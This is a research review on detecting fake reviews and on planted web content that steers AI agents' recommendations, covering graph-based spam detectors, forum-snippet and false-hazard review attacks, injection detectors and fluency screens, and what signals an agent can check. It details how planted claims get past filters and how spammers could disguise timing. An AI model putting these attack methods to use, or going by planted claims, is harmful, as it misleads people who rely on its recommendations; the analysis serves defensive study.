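Trained on 40% of the data, CARE-GNN had an AUROC of 0.76 on Yelp. A standard graph network that averaged all neighbors had 0.52, barely better than chance, and the best earlier fraud detector had 0.62. On the Amazon musical instruments data, CARE-GNN had 0.90, the standard network 0.74, and the earlier detector 0.86.

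The Amazon result is hard to interpret because the "fraudsters" were reviewers with less than 20% helpful votes, and the earlier Amazon study by Mukherjee and colleagues found that helpfulness votes were a poor indicator of spammers. CARE-GNN's initial predictions, which ignore the network, also did about as well as the full system on the Amazon data, although the network clearly helped on Yelp.

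Dou and colleagues also present evidence that spammers use camouflage. On Yelp, only 5% of the reviews linked to a filtered review by matching stars were filtered too. But this could happen even if spammers weren't trying to hide, because popular businesses have many honest reviews and therefore most of the links. Filtering links by similarity also assumes that spammers resemble one another more than they resemble honest users. *CAMERA* (2026) found that detectors that remove links between dissimilar accounts did well on Reddit data but poorly on other datasets, including one from Instagram.

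A spammer can also study the detector and change tactics. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gave a simulated spammer five strategies and found that it could always get some spam past any single fixed detector. Many detectors had high recall, yet the campaign still achieved most of its aim. Moderators can check only the most suspicious reviews, and clumsy fakes from new accounts use up those checks, while a few fakes from "elite" accounts, to which the site gives more weight, keep the target's rating high. The paper's system, Nash-Detect, combines several detectors and adjusts their weights against a spammer that keeps changing its mix of strategies. It tries to limit the change in the target's revenue rather than the number of fakes missed.

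### FraudSquad and machine-written reviews

Language models remove most of the clumsy wording that used to expose a campaign, so the review network might matter more. To test this, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built three test collections in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*. They chose 500 low-rated Amazon products and had a language model write five favourable reviews of each, giving it the product's description and one genuine review. They did this once each with Llama 3, Qwen2 and a smaller Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

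They then simulated a spammer who had taken over existing accounts. Each account posted two of the fakes as five-star reviews within five days of the product's first real review. The fakes made up 2.8% of each collection.

The FraudSquad detector turns each review into an embedding and links reviews in the same three ways CARE-GNN does on Yelp. A graph transformer then learns how much weight to give each neighbouring review, and how much to rely on neighbours versus the review itself. It trained on labels for only 1% of the reviews. In each table cell, the first figure is precision and the second is recall. Each detector flagged a fixed share of reviews, 3% on the machine-written collections and 15% on Yelp.

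| Detector | Llama 3 | Qwen2 | Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Yelp hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (recurrent network) | 69%, 57% | 48%, 56% | 76%, 58% | 13%, 2% |
| CARE-GNN | 46%, 49% | 44%, 48% | 48%, 51% | 19%, 21% |
| GTAN, another graph network | 63%, 68% | 45%, 48% | 65%, 69% | 21%, 24% |
| FraudSquad | 91%, 98% | 92%, 99% | 89%, 96% | 34%, 38% |

FraudSquad's results on machine-written reviews are almost as good as they could be, since flagging 3% of reviews when only 2.8% are fake limits precision to about 93%. The comparison with the other graph networks is uneven because they used hand-made features, while FraudSquad had an embedding of the full text. When Liu and colleagues removed the graph, embeddings alone still did reasonably well. The graph improved results on every collection but helped most with human-written spam. Adding the hand-made features to FraudSquad made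 little difference.

The simulation also made the fakes easier to find than they might be on a real site. Five five-star reviews posted in one week for an unpopular product form a tight cluster because they share a product, a rating and a month. Every fake in a collection came from one model and one prompt. The genuine reviews were all from 2022, when few customers were using chatbots, so FraudSquad may have partly learned to tell machine writing from human writing.

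The Yelp column is probably a better guide to difficult cases, even though its labels are imperfect. FraudSquad missed 62% of the reviews Yelp filtered, and two thirds of its flags were wrong by Yelp's labels.

### TH-GNN and machine-run accounts

A language model can also run an entire fake account. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) studies this threat in shilling attacks, where attackers create fake users so that a recommender system will recommend a chosen item to real ones. Agent4SR, the most advanced of the five attacks simulated in the paper, uses a language model to invent a person with particular tastes, review and rate plausible items to suit that person, and give the target item the highest rating.

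TH-GNN scores each user with three kinds of evidence:

- A graph transformer covers users, reviews and items, with separate weights for each type of node and link. It also takes account of the time between connected events.
- Embeddings represent the user's reviews and the descriptions of the items reviewed.
- A small recurrent network reads the gaps between the user's reviews in order, which can reveal bursts.

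The researchers added fake users to data from MovieLens (a film-rating site), Amazon books, Amazon clothing and Yelp, equal to 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the number of real users. They compared TH-GNN with three other detectors, one based on rating statistics, one on text and one on graph structure. Against Agent4SR, TH-GNN had an average F1 of 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the text detector, 0.705 for the graph detector and 0.675 for the statistical one.

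They also retrained TH-GNN with parts removed. These results are averages over all five attacks, with one fake user for every 100 real users.

| Version | F1 | Fake users caught | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TH-GNN | 0.872 | 90% | 4.1% |
| Without text | 0.839 | 86% | 5.7% |
| Simpler graph network, same weights for all types | 0.830 | 85% | 6.1% |
| Without timing | 0.821 | 84% | 6.5% |

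On this evidence, timing matters most and text least. Swarup and colleagues say text was the most important cue against Agent4SR in particular, but TH-GNN's F1 against Agent4SR was 0.821 on the MovieLens data, which has no review text, and 0.816 to 0.834 on the three collections with text. So timing and graph structure seem to be enough to detect fluent machine-run profiles, at least in this simulation.

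There are good reasons to doubt the figures, though. Suppose a site has 10,000 real users and 100 fakes. At the rates in the table, the full model would catch about 90 fakes and wrongly flag 410 real users. That gives a precision of 18% and an F1 of about 0.30, compared with the reported 0.872. For every detector, the false-alarm rate for each attack is also identical to three decimal places on all four collections, which is very unlikely for separate measurements on such different data. The text detector also has an F1 of 0.714 against Agent4SR on MovieLens, where it had no text to read.

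The simulated attack was also conspicuous. Each fake user could review up to 10% of the catalogue, which for Amazon books would be about 15,200 titles, while real users in that collection averaged nine reviews. The study therefore offers a reasonable design for a detector, but only weak evidence of how well it works.

### If the attacker also varies the timing

Swarup and colleagues leave attacks that deliberately disguise their timing to future work. An attacker could easily build one by copying the gaps between a real user's reviews and having each fake account post on that schedule. A person would find this tedious, but software can easily wait for months. Adding fake users equal to 0.5% of MovieLens users would take about 30 accounts, which could join one at a time, about five weeks apart, over the three years of the data.

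The study reports an F1 of 0.821 for the version of TH-GNN without timing, which gives a rough idea of how well detection would work if spammers posted on a natural schedule. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers trained this version without timing data. A working detector would have learned to rely on timing and might treat a natural schedule as evidence that reviews are genuine.

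We can calculate the effect with ColluEagle's simpler formula. If Ana, Ben and Cal reviewed an attraction in that order, 30 days apart, Ana's link to Ben would have a strength of 0.74 and remain, but her link to Cal would fall to 0.51 and disappear. Their prior would drop from 0.73 to 0.48, and at that level their messages to one another would carry almost no suspicion. They would still rank above an account with a prior of 0.2. If their reviews were 48 days apart, they would have no links.

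The delay is a serious obstacle for a large campaign. Posting 20 five-star reviews of one tour, each 48 days after the last, would take two and a half years, while posting three would take about three months. A platform could widen ColluEagle's time window to catch slower campaigns, but this would also link each spammer to more honest customers, and camouflage would work better.

A spammer with only one target gives network methods even less evidence. If a jeep company reviews its own tour from three new accounts, those accounts need no camouflage, because they have no links to other paying businesses. The accounts would also add no links between the tour and any other product in the network that He and colleagues built.

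## Planted content that changes an agent's choice, and the text screens that miss it

Three fake reviews from new accounts could influence an agent much more than a person, because the agent may read only a few pages before it chooses, while a person may scroll past hundreds of other reviews. Two experiments from 2026 measured how planted posts affect an agent's choice, and both tried text screens on those posts.

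### Short additions to forum pages

The forum-page study by Zhang and colleagues started from pages that research agents find on their own. Its 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing antivirus software. In at least ten of the topics, each of the three agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) retrieved at least one page of user-generated content for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions.

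The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and altered them only if they included the chosen page. It then added about 13 words to that page's snippet to promote an invented business or product. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the agents' reports.

The table shows the results when the researchers altered one page per topic. Exposure is the share of runs in which the altered text reached the agent, citation is the share of reports that cited the altered page, and mention is the share of reports that named the promoted target.

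| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The mention rate across all runs is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate in exposed runs, which is in the last column. For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The 38–51% that the paper's abstract gives as the share of reports citing the planted text is the range of mention rates in exposed runs only. Across all runs, the attack put the target's name in 22–37% of reports, rising to 33–46% with three altered pages per topic.

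The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM adds every snippet it receives to its store of sources, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to the section it is writing, which filtered out some of the planted text. Results also varied by topic, as STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service in every exposed run but never named an invented cryptocurrency.

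A snippet has about 25 words, so the planted text made up roughly a third of the altered snippet. The researchers therefore also tested full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words to the end of each. The planted text was then between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved, but 18–31% of reports still named the target.

After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of a forum about medical supplements said that people were already attempting such attacks there. Zhang and colleagues then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named a compound that does not exist.

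The researchers did not attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant posting false content on the live web. They examined only which pages two commercial agents cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's deep research agent. Gemini may therefore be vulnerable, but the researchers did not measure an attack's success rate on either product. Their simulation also assumed that moderators would leave the post up and that the search engine would index it.

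Getting a fake item mentioned is also a weaker result than getting it chosen. In one example, Co-STORM's report recommended an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside several real ones, so a family reading it might still have picked a real one.

### Ordinary reviews that report a false hazard

Zendel and colleagues measured how often a model chose the attacker's listing, not just how often it named that listing. They tested 50 requests for each of ten travel services, including jeep tours, taxis and wineries. For each service, they gave the model one page of reviews and listings. A quarter of the reviews were planted, all promoting the same fictitious provider. The model always received the page, so their figures correspond to the last column of the forum study's table.

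The main attack used reviews that reported a safety hazard at the genuine providers. For comparison, the researchers put the same number of other planted texts in the same position on the page:

| Planted text | Runs in which the model chose the target |
|---|---|
| Commands to the model | 66.0% |
| Reviews reporting a hazard at the genuine providers | 60.4% |
| Reviews accusing the genuine providers of unethical conduct | 8.2% |
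| Reviews that only praised the target | 6.8% |
| None | 0.7% |

The hazard reviews beat the misconduct reviews on all four models in this comparison, by 23 to 84 percentage points. Accusing competitors of misconduct was not significantly more effective than praise alone, so attacking the competition does not by itself explain why the hazard reviews worked.

Zendel and colleagues attribute the attack's success to models' training to avoid harm. This may explain the hazard reviews, but comparisons of service and false endorsements worked too:

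| Model | Comparison of service | False hazard | False endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | 83.7% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 85.5% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73.5% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% |

On four of the six models, comparisons of service worked best, so a screen that looked only for safety claims would miss much of the threat. (Llama and the small DeepSeek model have identical figures in two columns, which may be a copying error.) Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant, but it was the only model on which hazard reviews worked better than both alternatives. Its results also varied widely between services, which its average does not show. In a separate test on jeep tours, taxis and historical tours, the hazard reviews succeeded in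 52.7% of its answers.

A language model scored the answers and judged that most successful hazard attacks led the agent to rule out a genuine provider. On four of the models tested, 97–99% of successful attacks did so. A person who rechecked 100 answers agreed with the scoring of success 90% of the time but agreed less on the reasoning behind each choice, so the success rates are more reliable than the explanation for them.

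### How few reviews are enough

A real attacker would struggle to write a quarter of the reviews on a popular page, so Zendel and colleagues expanded the jeep-tour page to 120 reviews and varied the number of planted ones. The attack succeeded in 74% of answers with four planted reviews and 78% with 32. They tested only one service and two models, with 25 requests each. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose the target in 96% of answers with four planted reviews and 92% with 32, while Grok 4.3 did so in 52% and 64%.

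Four new accounts could post those reviews, which is too little activity for most behavioural detectors to work with.

The attack is less effective if the agent has to find the page first. In a test on taxis and jeep tours, the researchers put planted reviews on two of the nine or ten pages available for each service. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose the target 98% of the time when it received a planted page directly, but 30–57% of the time when it used keyword search. With a search method that compares meaning, it chose the target 1–31% of the time, depending on how many pages the search returned. The rates were lowest when the search rarely returned a planted page.

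To test AI browsers, which can skip this search step, the researchers put one page on their own website and asked each of four browser agents for a recommendation 20 times per attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the target in all 20 runs with hazard reviews and in four with injected commands. Perplexity's Comet chose it in 12 runs with hazard reviews and OpenAI's Codex browser in four, but injected commands never worked on either. Brave's assistant chose it every time with both attacks. Hazard reviews can therefore change what commercial products recommend, though a test on a single page gives only a rough idea of how often.

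*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) also found that claims worked better than commands. Its automated attacker could revise one page up to 20 times while the model's other sources stayed the same. On Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, claims in the visible text moved a chosen business to first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for commands.

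### How an injection detector works

An injection detector is usually a small transformer that developers train on examples labelled as injections or harmless text. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5, the system drops the text or stops the task to ask a person.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors on two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with injected commands. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught when Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts.

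| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Training data explains much of this variation. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 texts from BIPIA, so its 95% reflects its performance on familiar material. It had also seen most of the attack commands used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed those commands inside product listings, PIGuard caught 52% of them, about the same as the 56% it caught of commands it had never seen. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data, so recognising an attack's wording is not enough.

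Planted testimony gets past a detector partly because the attacks in its training data contain commands to an AI system, while a review claiming that a certification has lapsed looks much like the ordinary text that developers label as harmless. To add false warnings to the training data, a developer would first need to know which warnings were false. The same labelling problem limits text classifiers on review sites.

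### Success behind a filter

Zendel and colleagues tested their planted texts on ProtectAI v2, which is free to download, and Lakera Guard, a commercial service. The pass rate is the share of texts that a detector considers harmless. They estimated the success of an attack behind a detector as

success behind the filter = success without a filter × pass rate.

For hazard reviews behind Lakera Guard, this gives 0.604 × 0.78 = 0.471.

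| Text | Success without a filter | ProtectAI pass rate | Success behind ProtectAI | Lakera pass rate | Success behind Lakera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reviews | 60.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 78% | 47.1% |
| Injected commands | 66.0% | 54% | 35.7% | 16% | 10.6% |
| Misconduct reviews | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Genuine reviews | – | 100% | – | 92% | – |

By this estimate, hazard reviews are 1.7 times as effective as commands when ProtectAI screens the text, and 4.4 times as effective when Lakera Guard does. The ProtectAI result is weak evidence about detectors in general, because ProtectAI v2 did badly in Liu's tests. The Lakera Guard result is more informative, because Lakera Guard caught most of the commands. It flagged 22% of the hazard reviews, but also 8% of the genuine ones.

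The formula covers an attack that uses a single text, but an attacker can post several. If there are four planted reviews, the detector screens each one independently, and one is enough to sway the agent, the chance that at least one of four commands gets past Lakera Guard is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. Commands would then succeed in about 33% of runs instead of 10.6%. The filter would offer almost no protection against hazard reviews, because at least one of the four would almost always get through. Their success rate would stay at about 60%, only 1.8 times that of commands.

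Both assumptions are uncertain. Reviews written from one template may all pass the filter or all fail it, and the researchers tested no fewer than four planted reviews. But since four worked about as well as 32, a filter that removes a fifth of the planted reviews will probably have little effect on the agent's choice.

### Why fluency is a poor signal

Another kind of screen looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. Perplexity measures this as

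perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of words or word fragments and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Some attacks use strings of odd characters that software has optimised to mislead a model, and these have very high perplexity. A filter that drops such text therefore stops them.

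Zhang and colleagues tested three text screens on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 genuine ones of similar length. The planted snippets had lower perplexity on average, meaning a language model could predict them more easily, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would tend to discard genuine snippets and keep planted ones. The AUROC was 0.675 for perplexity, 0.615 for a measure based on the rank of each word among the model's predictions, and 0.650 for Binoculars.

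Removing unusually fluent text instead would work poorly because the fluency scores of planted and genuine snippets overlap too much. Lower scores mean more fluent text, and the scores averaged 3.29 for planted snippets and 3.51 for genuine ones, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.45. If both sets follow a normal distribution, a filter that removed the most fluent 5% of genuine snippets would catch only about 3% of the planted ones. To catch 78%, it would have to remove half of the genuine snippets.

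This happens because the planted snippets are fairly uniform, while genuine posts range from polished to barely readable. The planted text is probably fluent partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote it. An attacker who wrote 13 words by hand could make them look even more like other people's posts.

### Asking a language model to judge each page

A language model can look for signs of manipulation that a perplexity score cannot capture, such as a sudden recommendation for an unknown company. The simplest version of this screen makes one extra model call for every search result. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many calls this would add to each question:

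| Agent | Screening user-generated content only | Screening every result |
|---|---|---|
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Screening only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of calls the agents already make, while screening everything would add 33–61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable for any purchase that matters, but the narrower screen would miss planted text on other sites. A small trained classifier would need less computation per page, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train it on.

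*GuardAgent* (2026) tested whether a language model could detect text designed to promote items in recommender systems that use language models. With only a description of the task, the model caught 32% of the promotional texts on one dataset and 17% on another, with at most 2% false alarms. Adding written rules raised detection to 75% and 48%, with at most 8% false alarms, but an attacker who knows the rules can write text that evades them.

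Agents also notice some kinds of planted text without a separate judge. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 69% of planted texts that tried to change its objective, and GLM-5 flagged 38%. Both models less often flagged text that misstated facts about their situation. A false review of a jeep company is closer to the second kind, because it leaves the family's request unchanged and gives the agent false information about the options.

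### Checking the claim instead of the wording

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two messages from a website that sells airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A detector can recognise the first as a command, but the second is an ordinary offer if the promise is true and a scam if it isn't. Its wording cannot settle which, so Schlichtkrull proposes that agents use automated fact-checking, a method that researchers first developed for news and political claims. For a review about a jeep company's lapsed certification, the process would have five steps:

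1. Decide whether the claim is worth checking. This one is, because it could rule out the company.
2. Look for other evidence, such as the licensing authority's register.
3. Find out how trustworthy the review's source is.
4. Weigh the evidence and decide whether to believe the claim, or conclude that there isn't enough evidence to tell.
5. Explain the decision to the family.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models from 2025 or earlier on 60 invented scenarios. In each, a search returned a misleading document about a subject such as healthcare, a charity or a worthless product, and the model decided whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models included the document 88% of the time on average, and the most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 62% of the time. The average fell to 39% when the prompt also contained a sentence refuting the document, to 15% when it contained a warning about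 the source instead, and to 5% when it contained both.

These results show that models can use a good fact-check, but Schlichtkrull had written the fact-checks and source warnings in advance. An agent would have to find the evidence itself, and Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems verify only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. Every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test does not show how often an incorrect fact-check would make an agent ignore an honest warning.

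Reviews are also harder to check than most news stories. A register may show whether a company's certification has lapsed, but there is usually no public record of whether a guide was rude or a jeep's back seat lacked a belt. Zendel and colleagues tried a simpler defence, instructing the agent to look for independent support before ruling out a provider on safety grounds.

### Results for newer models

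Recent models resist planted commands much better than earlier ones did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of commands planted in third-party content, up from 96.23%, apparently the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that injections failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. These tests used malicious instructions, so they do not measure how well the models handle false testimony.

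In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested false claims on ten models, including some from summer 2026. They planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 real web pages and gave each agent 120 shopping questions. The planted pages contained no commands. The table gives the share of exposed runs in which the final answer presented an invented brand favourably, even if only as "worth considering". In some runs, the prompt warned the agent to be careful about the evidence it found.

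| Model | Direct claim | Direct claim, with warning | Claim within a guide or review | Claim within a guide or review, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 17.2% | 38.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 32.3% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

The warning helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 considerably but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 96.23% in OpenAI's system card is for GPT-5.6 Sol, it resisted nearly all commands but endorsed an invented brand in a third to a half of exposed runs. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that training a model to resist commands does not necessarily protect it from false claims.

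Averaged over the ten models, the warning led agents to make 1.8 more searches and page visits per question and use about 25% more tokens, and it made their answers slightly less useful. Reasoning at length before answering also helped. Without the warning, it lowered Kimi K3's endorsement rate across all the planted claims from 47.8% to 38.1%.

Neither Zendel and colleagues nor Bi and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra. Evidence from live products is more recent, but it cannot isolate the effect of planted text. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network of accounts that publish paid promotional articles for companies on Chinese platforms. Between 13 and 24 October 2026, they asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin, ten questions that the articles were designed to answer. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% to 20% came from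 the network, depending on how strictly they defined a page's connection to it.

In a larger set of questions put to eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. Some of those clients might have been named without the articles, so 52% is not an attack success rate. The articles' influence is easier to see in Wenxin's answers about road bikes. When the researchers asked for a ranking of brands, Wenxin twice repeated a slogan that calls one of the network's clients "king", and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the slogan in their titles.

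Each of the network's articles reads like an ordinary buyer's guide, so Tang and colleagues searched for the names of the network's clients instead of trying to recognise the articles by style. They looked for accounts that promoted several clients, used the same titles as other accounts, or posted about the same client within a day of at least two other accounts.

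## Which behavioural signals can replace text signals for an agent

Behavioural signals can replace text signals for anyone who has enough records of who posted what and when. The platform usually has these records, but a planning agent seldom does. Tang and colleagues could find the promotional network by comparing accounts because they had collected hundreds of thousands of articles. An agent that has fetched a dozen pages has far less to compare.

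### Who holds each signal

The table lists the evidence that the detectors in earlier sections use, and how much of it reaches an agent.

| Signal | Data required | Who holds it | Does it survive in a search snippet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and internet addresses | Logs of every login and post | Platform only | No |
| Purchases | Order or booking records | Platform only, but anyone who reads the page can see a "verified purchase" mark | No |
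| Account history | Joining date and all past posts | Anyone who crawls the site, if profiles are public | No |
| Timing on one page | Date of every review of the product | Anyone who reads the whole page | At most one date |
| Timing of one account | Date of everything the account posted | Anyone who crawls the site, though often only the platform has the exact time | No |
| Shared targets | List of everything each account reviewed | Anyone who crawls the site | No |
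| Rating patterns | Each account's ratings and each product's average | Anyone who crawls the site; for a single product, anyone who reads the page | At most the product's average |
| Repeated wording | Text of many reviews | Anyone who reads the page, for copies on that page; anyone who crawls the site, for the rest | Partly, if several results share a title or phrase |

An agent that reads a whole review page can look for a burst or a reused template with almost no extra work. Account histories take much longer to check. A page with 120 reviews may have 120 profiles to fetch, which would take almost three minutes at the pace of Tang and colleagues' crawler (one request every 1.4 seconds). The agent would have to repeat this for every other company on its list.

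Many agents don't get the full page. The research agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked usually work from search snippets, because platforms such as Reddit block direct scraping. Snippets rarely include the author's name, and without it the agent can't look up the account, even if the profile is public.

### Forty accounts and twelve hotels

The next four cases apply the detectors to invented campaigns. They are reasoning about how the methods work, not reported experiments. Three of the campaigns use accounts on a review site or forum:

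| Detector | Forty accounts, twelve hotels | Four new accounts, one page | One comment, one thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial test on an account's ratings | Too few ratings per account | Too few ratings | No ratings |
| Itemset mining and GSRank | Finds the group | No shared set of three products | Nothing to compare |
| Co-bursting | Only if accounts post several reviews in one sitting | No gaps to measure | Nothing to compare |
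| DeFrauder and ColluEagle | Find the group | Find a group, but honest newcomers can look the same | Nothing to compare |

Suppose forty accounts promote twelve hotels over a month. Each account gives five stars to six of the hotels, chosen at random, and posts about every five days. Two accounts then share three hotels on average, and 72% of the 780 possible pairs share at least three, which is enough for itemset mining to return them. ColluEagle would link practically every pair, because a month is well within its time limit for matching ratings. Few genuine guests review six hotels in a month, so the group would stand out clearly from them.

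The platform can run these detectors, and so can anyone who has crawled the twelve pages. The family's agent will usually miss the same public evidence if it reads only the first screen of each page. Suppose it opens the pages of three of the hotels. Each hotel has 200 reviews, 20 of them fake, and its page displays ten at random. The chance that the agent sees the same fake account on two of the pages is only about 7%. If it read all 600 reviews, it would find about 20 accounts that had praised at least two of the three hotels.

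### Four new accounts on one page

Suppose four new accounts appear on a review site in the same week. Each posts only one review, giving an established jeep company one star, saying its certification has lapsed and recommending a rival. The company's page has 116 other reviews from the past two years, six of them with one star. In the tests by Zendel and colleagues, four planted reviews among 120 swayed the agent most of the time.

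An agent that reads the whole page can see that something unusual has happened, since the company normally gets about three one-star reviews a year. DeFrauder and ColluEagle would group the four accounts for the same reason.

But a real lapse could produce the same four reviews. Several people who have never reviewed anything might open accounts to warn others in the week that news of a dangerous tour gets out. Timing and ratings show that the reviews have a common cause, which could be one spammer or one real incident. A filter that removed every such group would remove some of the most important warnings.

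The platform has better evidence. If all four accounts used one phone, a single person probably wrote the reviews. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because guests on the same hotel connection also share one. If the site also took the bookings, its records show whether any of the four went on the tour.

The agent learns about bookings only if the site marks reviews by confirmed customers. These marks also make an attack more expensive. At $100 a seat, four confirmed reviews attacking a rival would cost $400, and the rival would keep the money. Confirmed reviews praising the attacker's own company would cost less, because the attacker gets the fare back, minus the site's commission.

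### One comment in one thread

A group detector compares accounts in pairs, and n accounts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Forty accounts therefore allow 780 comparisons, four allow six, and one allows none.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) explains that such detectors treat a surprising lack of independence between users as evidence of coordination, because genuine users act more or less independently. This dependence may show up in shared content, matching times and places, or linked identities. A single planted comment cannot show it, because the spammer controls nothing else in the thread to compare the comment with. Better training data or a lower threshold would not supply that second item.

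The spammer doesn't need a second item either. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the planted text on one topic, cancelling a broadband contract. When the text reached the agent, about eight words got the target named in 15–43% of runs, depending on the agent, and about 21 words in 50–100%.

The remaining signal is the account's own record. A day-old account that recommends an unknown company deserves little trust, and forums often publish the joining date and past comments. But the spammer may have bought an old account, and honest people also join a forum to answer one question. Votes from other readers could substitute for this record, but a spammer can fake them. Zendel and colleagues found that fake upvotes changed their attack's success rate by at most seven percentage points, in no consistent direction, so votes seem to have little effect on the models they tested.

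The platform may have something to compare later if the same account or company appears in other threads. It can then remove the original comment, but an agent may already have booked the tour.

### Three new websites that praise one product

Suppose the agent is also looking for a portable child seat and finds three websites, each on a recently registered domain, that all recommend the same model. The websites have histories and connections that can be examined even though there are no reviewers, and much of this evidence is public.

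Domain age is a weak signal, though it is the obvious counterpart of account age. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise fake news outlets from 33 features of each site's domain name, security certificate and hosting, without reading the articles. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on a balanced dataset. Time since registration ranked only 21st in importance. The most important feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune", which a site about child seats wouldn't have.

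Hounsel and colleagues then ran the classifier for five days on 1.3 million websites and checked 100 of those it labelled as disinformation. Only 5% of the labels were right. One cause is that fake news outlets are rare among all websites. Another may be that only about a third of the fake outlets in the training data were still online, compared with all the real ones, so the classifier could have learned to recognise abandoned sites. The researchers thought the classifier was still useful to a person who could quickly discard the false alarms. But an agent that dropped flagged pages automatically would wrongly discard about 19 sites for each disinformation site it caught.

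Shared hosting can reveal a network that text comparison misses. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes a content farm in a large collection of Slovak web pages. A check for near-duplicates missed it, but the pages all sat on Google's free Firebase hosting, under names made from a financial keyword and random letters. A rule that selected two Firebase domains matched 1.4 million pages, 5.3% of the collection. But only about three quarters of the 19 pages sampled were defective, so the rule would also have removed legitimate sites on the same host.

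Shared codes for Google's advertising and analytics services are stronger evidence that websites have a common owner. In *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022), Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues crawled 962,000 popular sites and linked those that had a code in common. About 52% of the sites had an older-style analytics code and 10% had an advertising code. Some groups contained thousands of unrelated sites, because companies that manage advertising for others put their own code on every client's pages. After the researchers excluded these companies and removed weak links, they had 2,369 groups covering about 11,000 sites, most of them pairs.

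An agent could compare these codes for the three child-seat sites if its fetch tool returns the page's source code and not just the readable text. A match would be good evidence that the sites are not independent, but the lack of one would be little evidence that they are, since a single owner may have used separate accounts or none. Hounsel and colleagues found that a feature based on analytics codes did not make their classifier more accurate.

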